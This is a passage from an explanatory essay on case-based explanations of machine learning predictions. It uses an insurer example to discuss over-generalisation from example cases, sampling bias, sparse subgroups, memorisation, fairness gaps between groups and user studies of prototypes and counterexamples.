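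*Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2011) describes an earlier version with 188 participants, in which the harm lessened with practice. Someone like Sarah reads her explanation once and gets no feedback, so practice is unlikely to help her.

The same habit helps when there is a rule to find. In *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, Kon and Lombrozo showed people eight creatures that ate either flies or crabs. The direction of the snout predicted the food for all eight, and a more obvious feature, whether the creature lived on land or in water, predicted it for six. For some participants, the two exceptions were newborns with a distinctive colour, so they could also predict perfectly by using habitat and reversing the answer for newborns.

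People asked to explain were more likely to find the snout rule than people who wrote down their thoughts. Kon and Lombrozo found no sign that the newborn rule weakened this effect, although in the first experiment the effect wasn't significant among participants who saw newborns. They conclude that people who are explaining look for one simple rule without exceptions, even when a rule with exceptions predicts perfectly.

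Many models contain no such rule. The insurer's model might add up small contributions from mileage, experience, past accidents and night driving. If the three refused drivers Sarah sees all drive a lot at night, she may well conclude that they were refused for night driving, even if the model gives it little weight.

None of these experiments explained the predictions of a deployed model, which seriously limits what a designer can conclude from them. The participants learned about invented vehicles, creatures and donors, usually over several rounds with feedback. Sarah knows something about driving, which might help her reject a silly pattern or make a familiar one more convincing. Zubek and Kuncheva also note that experimenters design their training examples, which need not represent any real population. The experiments therefore show that the tendency exists, but not how many of an insurer's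 customers will draw a false conclusion.

### When people know that a case is unusual

A designer who labels unusual cases may not stop people from over-generalising from them. In 1980, Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett gave people a hardship story about a woman on welfare. According to *Biased sampling*, a Changing Minds web page that summarises the study, they told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare, told others that she was atypical, and told a control group nothing about how typical she was. Readers generalised from her to other people on welfare even when they had been told she was atypical.

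People don't always ignore the fact that a case is atypical. *The least likely of times* reports three studies in which some participants recalled an instance of an event and others recalled an instance that they knew should be atypical. The memories were equally atypical in both groups, but only the first group made extreme forecasts of how they would react to future events. People may be more likely to keep in mind that a case is unusual when they have looked for an unusual one themselves than when they read a label on somebody else's case. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure of this, and a designer would have to test any label with real users.

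Words such as "many" and "some" do not fully prevent over-generalisation either. *Generalization Bias in Science* (Peters, Krauss and Braganza, 2022) describes a study in which people memorised statements about invented animals. On average, they misremembered 63.5% of the statements about "many" animals as statements about the whole kind. In another study, people tended to accept that "lorches" have a feature after learning that 30% of lorches have it. When they learned instead that "lorches have the feature", they expected more than 90% of lorches to have it.

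An auditor could easily start the same chain by reading that many refused drivers drive at night, remembering this as "refused drivers drive at night", and telling a colleague, who assumes that nearly all of them do. Both studies, however, used Western participants and invented animals. Peters and colleagues also note that people are much slower to generalise from cases that contradict a stereotype. A reader who already believes that young drivers are reckless may therefore over-generalise from one young driver's accident and give too little weight to several young drivers with clean records.

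### How the cases were chosen

The conclusions people can reasonably draw from a set of cases depend on how the cases were chosen. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) give a Bayesian account of this, in which a person starts with a probability for each possible hypothesis and updates it as evidence arrives. *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation* (Poth, 2022) argues that this account should complement explanations based on similarity, not replace them. The account is still useful here because it makes explicit how the cases were chosen.

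Suppose Sarah sees that an insurer has refused three drivers, who drive 820, 870 and 950 miles a month. She considers two hypotheses equally likely: the insurer refuses everyone who drives between 800 and 1,000 miles a month, or it refuses everyone who drives between 0 and 2,000.

Under *strong sampling*, someone draws the cases at random from the refused drivers. If refused drivers are spread evenly over the range, each hypothesis makes any particular mileage within its range less likely as the range gets wider. After *n* cases,

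$$P(h\mid X)\propto\frac{P(h)}{|h|^{\,n}}$$

where *P*(*h*) is the starting probability of hypothesis *h* and |*h*| is the width of its range. The wide range is ten times the width of the narrow one, so a single case favours the narrow range by 10 to 1, and three favour it by 1,000 to 1. If the insurer really refused people at every mileage up to 2,000, it would be a remarkable coincidence for three random cases to fall so close together.

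Under *weak sampling*, someone picks drivers without regard to whether the insurer refused them, then looks up the decisions. Both hypotheses predict all three refusals, so the odds remain even.

A nearest-neighbours search that ignores outcomes is an example of weak sampling. The program picks drivers whose mileage is close to Sarah's 800, whatever rule the insurer follows. If Sarah takes them for a random selection of refused drivers, she will be almost certain that the insurer refuses only people who drive about as much as she does, even though their mileage is similar because of how the search chose them.

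People do take some account of how examples were chosen. *Sampling frames, Bayesian inference and inductive reasoning* (Hayes, Banner and Navarro, 2017) compared examples selected because they belonged to the same category with examples selected because they shared a property. Someone who checks only sparrows for a disease, for example, learns nothing about other birds. If she looks for diseased birds of every kind and finds only sparrows, she has evidence that other birds don't have the disease. In both of the paper's studies, people generalised more broadly from examples selected by category. In the first study, the gap narrowed when people saw examples with and without the property.

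However, people don't follow the theory exactly. Navarro, Dry and Lee (2011), in *Sampling assumptions in inductive generalization*, found that people mix the assumptions of strong and weak sampling, in proportions that depend on the information available. Evidence is harder to reason from when selection has removed some of the relevant cases. Hayes, Connor Desai and Kemp (2021), in *Censor Detection*, compared people's conclusions from such evidence with several models. The best model averaged people's prior beliefs with the sample they saw. It did better than a Bayesian model that corrected for the missing data, which suggests that people correct less than they should. But it failed to capture their answers when there were few observations, as there are in a case-based explanation.

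### Three matching cases out of three

The most misleading way to choose cases is to retrieve only those with the predicted outcome. Suppose the model predicts that Sarah will have an accident, and 55% of the drivers most like her had one. If the program picks three of these drivers at random, the probability that all three had accidents is 0.55³, or about 0.17, but if it picks only from those who had accidents, the probability is 1.

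Sarah could see the same three records in either situation, but they should affect her beliefs very differently. Suppose she starts by treating every accident rate for the group from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Three accidents in three random cases should raise her estimate from 50% to (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%, and make her 94% sure that more than half of such drivers have accidents. If the program filtered the cases, she has learned only that at least three such drivers had accidents, and her estimate should hardly change. If she doesn't know about the filter, she will estimate 80% when the true rate is 55%.

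Showing her more cases makes this worse. With ten filtered cases, the same calculation gives an estimate of 11/12, or 92%. If the ten cases were picked at random from this group, all ten would have had accidents only about once in 400 tries, but the filter produces that result every time.

The group's accident rate could also be low. If only 10 of the 200 drivers most like Sarah had accidents, the program could still use three of those 10 as its only examples. The explanation would look the same whether the prediction had strong support, weak support or almost none.

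A designer can introduce this filter by accident. The cosine between gradients, which Hanawa and colleagues recommend, depends partly on the recorded outcomes, so cases with the other outcome tend to rank lower even if nobody has excluded them.

The insurer should therefore tell Sarah how the program chose the cases and how many of the whole group had accidents, though a count from a small group can also mislead. The experiments by Hayes and colleagues give some reason to expect people to use information about how cases were selected. "We searched only for drivers who had accidents" is also much easier to act on than a general warning that cases may be unrepresentative.

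### Choosing cases by what the viewer will infer

Instead of correcting the viewer's conclusion afterwards, a designer can predict it and choose the cases accordingly. This is the idea behind *Bayesian teaching*, which Scott Cheng-Hsin Yang, Tomas Folke, Patrick Shafto and colleagues have applied to explaining models. The program contains a model of the viewer as well as the model that needs explaining. For each possible set of cases *E*, it calculates how strongly the viewer would come to believe the truth *θ* after seeing them, and favours the sets that work best:

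$$P_{\text{teach}}(E\mid\theta)=\frac{P_{\text{viewer}}(\theta\mid E)}{\sum_{E'}P_{\text{viewer}}(\theta\mid E')}$$

In Sarah's group, 55% of drivers had accidents. Suppose the program can show her three cases, and she treats them as random draws. The table gives the probability she would assign to the true rate after seeing each set of three, depending on which rates she thought equally likely at the start.

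| Drivers with accidents among the three | She considers 55% and 95% | She considers 5%, 55% and 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.10 |

If Sarah considers all three rates, the best set has two drivers with accidents and one without, which is also close to the real proportion. A filtered search always returns three drivers with accidents, which is a poor choice in both columns.

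But suppose the designer assumes that Sarah considers only 55% and 95%. The program then selects three drivers without accidents, because that is the strongest evidence against 95%. If Sarah had also thought of 5%, these three cases would lead her to believe it. Bayesian teaching therefore depends on an accurate model of the viewer, and an inaccurate one can mislead people more than random cases would.

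How people generalise also depends on how they think the cases were chosen. They are more willing to extend a property to new cases when the examples that share it are varied. Hayes, Navarro and colleagues found that this effect depends on people believing that someone helpful selected the examples (*The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, 2019). A viewer who knows that a program chose the cases to teach her something may read them differently from a viewer who thinks they were drawn at random, so the designer also needs to model what viewers believe about the selection.

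In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (2021), Yang and colleagues tested the method by asking people to predict how a model would classify images. Without explanations, participants expected the model to agree with their own judgement. Explanations chosen by Bayesian teaching weakened that assumption and improved their predictions. Whole example images helped people predict the model's correct answers for unfamiliar categories, while maps of the important parts of an image helped them detect its errors in familiar categories.

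This evidence is more direct than that from the category-learning experiments, because people were predicting a real model's behaviour. However, it is limited to choices between two image categories. A loan applicant's assumptions about a lender are likely to be harder to model than people's expectation that a classifier will classify images as they would.

### The same error among specialists

Peters and colleagues argue that even scientists generalise by default, often without meaning to. One reason they give is that nobody could check every possible qualification. If 100 people all differ in some way, there are more than 10³⁰ ways to divide them into those a claim covers and those it doesn't. Their article brings together other researchers' findings and doesn't test scientists directly, but research on language models contains a good example.

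To find out what a neuron in a language model responds to, researchers often run many sentences through the model and look for what the few that activate the neuron most strongly have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) tested this method with several datasets on BERT, a language model from Google. The top sentences from one dataset could suggest a single clear concept, while those from another suggested a different concept for the same neuron. They attributed the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which contains only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

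Suppose a neuron responds to both place names and numbers. The ten sentences that activate it most strongly might all be full of place names in a collection of travel reviews, but full of numbers in a collection of company accounts. A researcher who saw only the reviews would label it a place-name neuron. The ten sentences really do share a pattern, but the ranking and the dataset helped to create it, just as a search for similar drivers made Sarah's three cases look alike.

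Two methods from 2025 address parts of the problem. PRISM, by Kopf and colleagues, can give a neuron several descriptions instead of one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a neuron partly by its effect on the words the model produces, so the label doesn't depend only on the sentences that activate the neuron. Even with these methods, it isn't safe to trust a label that researchers have checked only against the dataset that suggested it. A place-name label should also predict which sentences in the company accounts activate the neuron, including those that activate it only moderately.

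## What sparse subpopulations do to the explanation

An insurer can tell Sarah how it chose her cases and still mislead her if it has insured few people like her. Suppose 4% of its customers work night shifts. They drive mostly after dark, but the insurer doesn't record occupations, so nothing in the data labels them as a group. Their nearest neighbours may be daytime drivers. The few cases that match may disagree with a correct prediction by chance. If an auditor asks for ten representative customers, the ten may include no night-shift workers.

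*Density* is how many cases lie in a given region of the feature space, where each feature is one dimension. *Coverage* is the share of a population for which the stored data contain sufficiently similar cases. Density depends on how much a group's members vary as well as how many there are, so a large, varied group can be sparser than a small group of nearly identical people. The calculations that follow use invented numbers for illustration.

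### Neighbours from another group

Suppose that cases lie evenly in a space of *d* dimensions with density ρ. A ball of radius *r* around a person then holds about ρ*V*<sub>d</sub>*r*<sup>d</sup> cases, where *V*<sub>d</sub> is the volume of a ball of radius 1 (π in two dimensions). Setting this number equal to *k* gives the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour:

$$r_k=\left(\frac{k}{\rho V_d}\right)^{1/d}$$

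If the density of cases falls to a fiftieth, the distance to the nearest neighbours grows by a factor of 50<sup>1/d</sup>, where d is the number of features. This factor is about 7 with two features and 2.2 with five. Although the factor is smaller with more features, everyone's neighbours are farther away. With 1,000 cases and features that each run from 0 to 1, the tenth neighbour is about 0.06 away with two features and 0.29 away with five, ignoring the edges of the space.

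The cases a user sees depend on when the search stops. Dodge distinguishes searches that cover a fixed distance from searches that continue until they have found *k* cases. If a fixed distance gives a daytime driver 100 cases, it gives a night-shift worker two where cases are a fiftieth as dense. A search for *k* cases always finds enough, but may have to include cases from outside the worker's group.

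Suppose drivers are plotted on two features, and a straight border separates daytime drivers from night-shift workers. There are 100 daytime drivers per unit of area on one side and 2 night-shift workers per unit of area on the other. One night-shift worker is 1 unit from the border. In the past, 60% of the night-shift workers and 30% of the daytime drivers had accidents.

| Neighbours shown | Distance to the last one | Night-shift workers | Daytime drivers | Average accident rate shown |
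|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 7 | 3 | 51% |
| 50 | 1.33 | 10 | 40 | 36% |

A model that has learned the difference between the groups will correctly predict an accident for her. With 50 neighbours, the explanation will make this prediction look wrong, since only 36% of the "similar" drivers had an accident. Showing more cases usually reduces noise, but here most of the extra cases come from the wrong group.

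If the program accepts only cases with the predicted outcome, it has to search even farther, through about 17 night-shift workers to find ten who had accidents.

If driving at night doesn't affect the model's prediction, a daytime driver who matches a night driver on everything else is still a good example of how the model treats her.

Dodge and colleagues avoided mixing groups where they could by counting only defendants with identical profiles. When nobody matched, their program used the single nearest person, so the explanation for a defendant with a unique profile was one other person's record instead of the percentage given for common profiles.

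### Small counts that contradict a correct prediction

The 95% interval for Iliana's ten matches was more than 50 percentage points wide. Such uncertainty can make a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain profile reoffend, that the model therefore predicts reoffending, and that one person's outcome tells us nothing about another's. The probability that fewer than half of *n* matching cases agree with the prediction is

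$$P=\sum_{i<n/2}\binom{n}{i}\,0.6^{\,i}\,0.4^{\,n-i}$$

| Matching cases | Fewer than half agree | Exactly half agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | Not possible |
| 10 | 17% | 20% |
| 20 | 13% | 12% |
| 50 | 6% | 4% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

With ten cases, five or fewer have the predicted outcome more than a third of the time, even though the model is right about the majority.

The model can be right about a profile with only five cases because a logistic regression learns its weights from all the cases, but the count in the explanation uses only those five.

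An auditor could easily mistake this noise for prejudice. Suppose the model is equally accurate for two racial groups, but a typical profile has 50 matching cases in one group and five in the other. About 6% of the explanations for the larger group would contradict the prediction, compared with about 32% for the smaller group. The auditor might conclude that the model fails the minority five times as often. The auditor is just as likely to make the opposite mistake and miss a real error. If the true rate is 40% and the model wrongly predicts reoffending, at least three of the five cases will appear to support the prediction 32% of the time.

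Some of the 16% of explanations that contradicted the prediction in the study by Dodge and colleagues may be noise of this kind. To check, the auditor can use the number of matching cases and the model's stated probability to calculate each explanation's chance of a contradiction, then add up these chances to get the expected number of contradictions. If the model gives a probability of 60% for each of 100 different profiles with five matching cases each, the expected number is about 32, so 32 contradictions would not be evidence against the model, but 50 would.

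Some participants in that study objected to small counts. One thought it unfair to compare a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom just over half had reoffended. If 12 of the 22 had reoffended, the 95% interval for the reoffending rate runs from about 35% to 73%, so the complaint was reasonable.

### Prototypes that leave a group out

Prototypes can omit a small group even if its members are so alike that one of them could represent all the rest. Suppose the data form two tight clusters that are far apart. Two cases in the same cluster have a similarity of 1, and two in different clusters have a similarity of 0. The smaller cluster contains a share *p* of the data and a share *q* of the prototypes. The three terms of the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which MMD-critic minimises, then become

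$$\text{MMD}^2=\big[p^2+(1-p)^2\big]-2\big[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\big]+\big[q^2+(1-q)^2\big]=2(p-q)^2$$

The discrepancy is 2*p*² if no prototype comes from the small group, and 2(*p* − 1/*m*)² if one of the *m* prototypes does. Including one lowers the discrepancy only if 1/*m* is less than 2*p*, so the group gets its first prototype when *m* exceeds 1/(2*p*). For night-shift workers, with *p* = 0.04, this threshold is 12.5.

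| Number of prototypes | None from the small group | One from the small group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0032 | 0.4232 |
| 12 | 0.0032 | 0.0038 |
| 13 | 0.0032 | 0.0027 |
| 25 | 0.0032 | 0 |

The group therefore has no prototype until the thirteenth is chosen, and a 1% group would have none until the fifty-first. The plot of the discrepancy does not show this gap, because the value stays at 0.0032 from the first prototype to the twelfth. A designer who stops adding prototypes when the score stops improving will stop at one and leave the group unrepresented.

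Criticisms may not reveal the gap either. The witness function doesn't guarantee Jitkrittum's summary of prototypes as majorities and criticisms as minorities. If no prototype comes from the small group, the function's value is *p* for that group and (1 − *p*) − 1, or −*p*, for the large one. The program ranks criticisms by absolute value, which is 0.04 in both groups, so a single criticism is as likely to come from the large group, which already has all the prototypes, as from the small one.

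A second criticism would come from the other cluster, because the program penalises similar criticisms. Jitkrittum's slides include a question about what would happen without this penalty. Part of the answer is that both criticisms could come from the large group. Even with the penalty, the auditor would not know which of the two criticisms represents people the prototypes missed. Keeping the sign of the witness function solves this, because only the missing group has a positive value.

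The tie arises because there are only two clusters. If there are two large clusters besides the night-shift workers, each with 48% of the data and half of the prototypes, the witness value is 0.04 for the night-shift workers and −0.02 for each large cluster, so the missing group stands out.

Other methods do better here. ProtoDash, which fits a weight to each prototype, would choose a night-shift worker second and give her a weight of 0.04. With *k*-medoids, the second choice depends on how varied the large group is. If the clusters are 4 units apart, a medoid for the night-shift workers reduces the average distance to the nearest medoid by 0.04 × 4, or 0.16. *k*-medoids will instead choose a second daytime driver if he brings the other daytime drivers more than about 0.17 units closer to a medoid on average.

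### How models learn from rare cases

The few cases from a rare group barely affect a logistic regression, but large neural networks can fit individual training cases, including strange and mislabelled ones. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that fitting individual cases can be necessary for accuracy.

He models the data as a mixture of subpopulations, with a long tail of rare ones, many of which contribute only one case to a training set of *n* cases. If a subpopulation makes up about 1/*n* of the population, more of its members will probably turn up later, and learning the label of its one case will help to classify them. If it is far rarer, learning the label is almost useless. A learner can't tell from one case which kind of subpopulation it came from, so the most accurate strategy is to learn the labels of both kinds.

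Feldman defines the *memorisation* of a training case as the probability that a model trained on all the data gives the case its recorded label, minus the same probability for a model trained without that case. If these probabilities are 95% and 20%, the memorisation is 0.75. His numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training cases, and the frequency of the *i*-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the training cases are then each the only one from their subpopulation. An algorithm that fails to fit these cases has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

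Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and comparing networks that had seen a given image with networks that hadn't. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. They also looked for memorised training images that raised the accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, 888 of the 10,000 test images had at least one such training image, and 774 of those had exactly one.

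Removing the influential training images and retraining reduced accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of that loss came from the affected test images. An influential training image usually looked very similar to the test image it affected, though the pairs with the strongest influence were mostly near-duplicates or photographs taken together.

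When a prediction depends largely on one training photograph, showing that photograph alone can explain the prediction better than showing ten similar cases, because the other nine would make it appear to rest on a pattern. Showing the photograph with its label also lets a reviewer notice if the label is wrong, an error the network may repeat for the whole subpopulation.

The rare training image that made the difference to a prediction can be hard to find. Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut: they trained one network on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on random subsets. This found only 38 CIFAR-100 images with a memorisation score of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. Most of the influential pairs it found had no visible resemblance. They conclude that most memorisation happens before the last layer, which leaves a memorised image close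 to others of its class in the network's representation. A search that compares activations in that representation may therefore return typical members of the class instead of the rare image.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) questions whether the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets, and warns that memorising labels can reduce accuracy when many of them are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that networks can also combine rare features memorised from different cases. If so, even the most influential case would only partly explain some predictions.

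Feldman's theory also implies that limits on memorisation harm rare groups most. One such limit is differential privacy, which restricts how much any one person's record can change a model. If a hospital trains its model with differential privacy, no single patient's record can have much effect on a prediction, so the hospital shouldn't present the only similar record in its training data as the reason for a rare patient's prediction.

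### Measured gaps between groups

Researchers have measured differences in explanation quality between groups, but mostly for explanations that don't use similar cases. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested four methods that explain a model by fitting a simpler one to its predictions. It measured *fidelity*, how closely the simpler model's output matches the original's, on data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and reoffending.

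The largest gap came from LIME, which fits a linear model around one prediction at a time. When LIME explained a neural network's predictions of which law students would pass the bar exam, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21 percentage points below the average. The gap was 2 points for a logistic regression on the same data, and below 1 point for both models on the reoffending data.

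Small group sizes probably contribute to such gaps, but they can't be the whole explanation. Balagopalan and colleagues found that the worst-served group was not always the smallest. Giving every group the same number of training cases when fitting decision trees as explanations also didn't reliably reduce the gaps. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) found gender differences in how faithfully six methods identified the words that mattered to language models, even though three of its four datasets had equal numbers of female and male sentences.

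*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that explanations can be worse for a group because of bias in the model or because of assumptions built into the explanation method. These two causes therefore need separating. An example of the second is a nearest-neighbours search with a fixed *k*, which assumes that *k* similar people exist. This is least likely to be true for a sparse group.

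More recent work also covers explanations that language models write. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how models justified decisions about people from different demographic groups and found significant differences on all eight of its measures, with the largest in vocabulary and hedging. For most pairs of prompts the explanations differed moderately, but for a few they differed extremely, which an average would not show.

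*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) measures the gap between the groups with the best and worst average explanation quality. The gap was substantial for ordinary language models and smaller for one trained to suppress demographic information and match human rationales. However, the best average minus the worst can never be negative, so noise alone produces a gap, and this gap is larger when groups are small. If two groups have equal true quality and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected gap is about 0.045 with 25 people in each group and 0.0045 with 2,500.

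None of these studies measured explanations by similar cases, so they give a designer reason to check for a gap between groups but no estimate of its size. The designer can compare groups on the distance from each person to the farthest neighbour shown, and on how often the model makes the same prediction for the retrieved cases as for that person.

### Remedies and their costs

Research on case-based reasoning has long dealt with gaps in the stored cases. The *competence* of a case base is the range of problems its cases can solve. Leake wants users to know how well the cases cover a problem, and he notes that some participants in the study by Binns and colleagues thought the coverage was too thin. He cites a 1995 policy by Barry Smyth and Mark Keane for deleting cases while preserving competence. An insurer that deletes old records to save space should take the same care, because a sparse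 group's only record may be the last one that covers similar people.

A designer can apply the idea to explanations by making a *coverage map*. For each person in a sample of likely users, the program checks whether the data contain at least a set number of cases within a set distance of that person. Suppose that coverage is 96% for 4,800 daytime drivers and 30% for 200 night-shift workers. Overall coverage is 93%, which hides the night-shift workers' low coverage, so the designer has to report coverage by group or region. The map also depends on the distance the designer will tolerate and on a sample that includes people the insurer rarely sees, and it can't detect differences that aren't recorded in the features.

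The designer can also search within groups. The night-shift worker near the border would then see ten other night-shift workers, but the farthest would be 1.30 units away instead of 1.06. The insurer would also have to record who works nights, and the worker may think that the model takes her job into account when it doesn't. If the groups are racial, collecting the labels may be legally sensitive, and showing people only cases of their own race could easily offend them.

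*Fair summarisation* fixes how many prototypes must come from each group, then picks the best cases within those limits. Proportional numbers don't help on a short list, because 4% of ten is 0.4, which rounds to zero. To include any night-shift workers, the designer has to over-represent them, which increases the discrepancy between the prototypes and the data.

| Night-shift workers among ten prototypes | Squared MMD |
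|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0032 |
| 1 | 0.0072 |
| 5 | 0.4232 |

Including a night-shift worker among the ten prototypes more than doubles the discrepancy, but the auditor learns that such customers exist. The discrepancy falls to zero if the night-shift worker has a weight of 0.04 and the other nine prototypes share the remaining 0.96, but the designer must then show the weights. If there are many small groups, including even one prototype from each can make the list too long to read.

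Reporting distances and counts is easier. The insurer could say that it found only four customers like her, that the nearest drives 300 miles a month more than she does, and that most customers have much closer matches. She would learn that the comparison is weak, but it would be no better, and an exact count may help someone identify the four customers.

The insurer could instead make the accident rate from a small group more stable by blending it with the model's estimate. If two of five matching drivers had accidents and the model's estimate is 60%, counting that estimate as 20 extra cases gives (2 + 12)/25, or 56%. But most of that figure comes from the model, so it can't serve as independent support for the prediction.

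The strictest option is to show no cases when they are too few or too distant. How many are enough depends on how one-sided the outcomes are. If the more common outcome has a true rate of 60%, it takes nearly 70 cases to keep the chance that it appears in only a minority of them below 5%. If its true rate is 80%, six are enough. A single minimum will therefore be too strict for some predictions and too lax for others.

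A minimum also affects groups unequally. With the coverage in the example, 192 daytime drivers and 140 night-shift workers would get no cases. Night-shift workers are 4% of customers but would make up 42% of those who get none. If the designer withholds cases, those people should get another kind of explanation, such as a sensitivity explanation, which needs no matching cases.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

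Searching within groups and fair summarisation both need group labels, but the relevant group may not be labelled. Feldman notes that subpopulations need not match any category a person would recognise, because they depend on how the learning algorithm represents the data.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied the problem in X-rays in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One network was trained to detect pneumothorax, which is air trapped around a lung. Its overall AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, was 0.87. But 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for images with a drain and only 0.77 for those without, and untreated patients are the ones in danger.

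The study didn't test explanations, but showing doctors similar cases could make this failure worse. If the network mistakes an untreated pneumothorax for a healthy chest, the nearest cases in its representation will probably be healthy chests. A doctor would then see ten healthy patients who seem to confirm the wrong prediction. The cases would accurately reflect the network's behaviour but still mislead the doctor about the patient.

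Rarity was only one cause of poor performance. A network that detected 98.1% of hip fractures found 91.1% of those in a less common location and 90.0% of the subtle ones. In another set of X-rays, images with metal hardware made up 11% of the abnormal ones, yet the network recognised them better than average, presumably because metal is easy to see. It did much worse on degenerative joint disease, which a designer who checked only small groups would miss, because it made up 43% of the abnormal images. Its signs are subtle, and only 60% of cases were originally labelled.

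Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding such groups. Experts can list the subclasses in advance and label the test data, but they will miss any they don't think of. Experts can also look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how a radiologist noticed the missing drains, but rare groups may produce too few errors to show a pattern. Finally, a program can cluster the cases by their activations and pick out clusters with high error rates. In the pneumothorax data, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster, which was a clear clue. In the other data, the shares of hardware were 29% and 26%, so clustering was almost no help.

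*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason clustering can fail. Training encourages a network to ignore differences that don't matter to its task, such as how a hospital took the image. If those differences do affect accuracy, the network's representation may no longer contain enough information to separate the affected group. Sorting the images by recorded attributes doesn't help when nobody recorded the relevant one. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly notes that training methods that protect the worst-served group generally assume someone can identify or approximate the groups. It proposes CAPRA, a method for finding them when the records are incomplete.

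For case-based explanations, the distance to the *k*-th neighbour is a useful check because it needs no labels. It would flag the night-shift workers as sparse even though the insurer doesn't know their occupations. It can't find a group mixed in with a dense one, as the untreated patients may be with healthy ones. To find such groups, the designer needs an expert to look at the model's errors, including those where all the neighbours matched the prediction.

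## Presenting the cases and testing them with users

Once an insurer has found suitable cases for Sarah, it has to decide how to show them and what to put beside them. Adding a driver with the opposite outcome, or marking the features that made a case relevant, could change what she concludes from the same cases. Researchers have tested several such additions with users, but in many of these studies they asked people what they thought of an explanation and didn't check whether it helped them judge the model.

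### Criticisms and counterexamples

Kim and colleagues tested criticisms in a pilot study, which Jitkrittum reproduces in the slides. Each question showed six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and one new photograph. Participants had to say which group the photograph belonged to. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

| What participants saw of each group | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
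|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 41% | 1.04 |
| Randomly chosen images | 55% | 38% | 1.31 |
| All the images | 56% | 33% | 1.86 |

The first three displays had the same number of images, and the last had at least 100. Seeing everything took longest and worked no better than seeing a few random images, which supports choosing examples carefully. The evidence for criticisms is much weaker. Only four people took part, and each answered 18 questions that counted. If the questions were spread evenly over the displays, each display got about 18 answers, and the gap between 87.5% and 75% is about two answers.

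A NeurIPS reviewer also pointed out that participants might have done well with randomly chosen criticisms. To test this, Kim and colleagues would have needed a fifth display that combined the prototypes with a few random images. They wrote that they planned to run a larger study.

The participants were learning how the dataset was grouped, not how a classifier would label the photographs. An auditor could adapt the task by using the insurer's decisions as the groups. People would see prototypes and criticisms of refused and accepted drivers, then say which decision the model made about a new driver.

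A designer can add a *counterexample*, a similar case with the opposite outcome, to the explanation of a single prediction. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, asked 89 people to assess a program that predicts whether someone leaving a pub is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The program bases its prediction on the most similar drinker in a set of 85 records. It displayed this drinker either alone or with one of three additions: a table of similarities and differences, the same comparison in sentences, or the most similar drinker on the other side of the limit.

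On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the version with the counterexample lowest. They found it less convincing and less useful for assessing the program, and were less inclined to trust the program in future. The table scored 0.3 to 0.4 points higher on each question. The three versions without a counterexample did not differ significantly from one another.

The low ratings don't necessarily mean that counterexamples are a bad idea. About half of the 12 predictions each participant saw were wrong, and nobody told them which. A very similar drinker with the opposite result is a good reason to doubt a wrong prediction, so people who understood the counterexample should have found the explanation less convincing. Gates and colleagues didn't measure whether participants spotted the errors, so the low ratings could mean that counterexamples confused people or that they worked. In an earlier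 study by Dónal Doyle and colleagues, counterexamples helped people who already thought a recommendation was wrong, but had little effect overall.

Until someone measures this directly, an insurer shouldn't leave out counterexamples just because people like them less. If four of Sarah's ten nearest neighbours had no accident, showing only the other six would be the kind of filtering that leads people to over-generalise.

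### Marking what matters in a case

Sarah can't tell from Claire's record which features made the model treat the two of them alike. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) addresses the same problem for photographs by drawing a box around the matching part of each image. Its main method has four steps.

1. Find the part of the new image that did most to produce the predicted class.
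2. Retrieve the 50 training images that are nearest to the new image in the network's internal representation.
3. Search those 50 for the part that the network represents most similarly. Skip any part that is less than a fifth as important as the most important part of its own image, so that the match isn't a piece of irrelevant background.
4. Show the new image beside the training image with the best match, with a box on each.

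They checked whether the marked parts of the training images mattered by covering them, training the network further and measuring its accuracy. With one version of the method, accuracy on bird photographs fell to 46%, compared with 62% when they covered random parts. On ImageNet, the figures were 66% and 68%, so the marked parts mattered only slightly more than random ones. The user study also used ImageNet, but with another version that generally did better in these comparisons.

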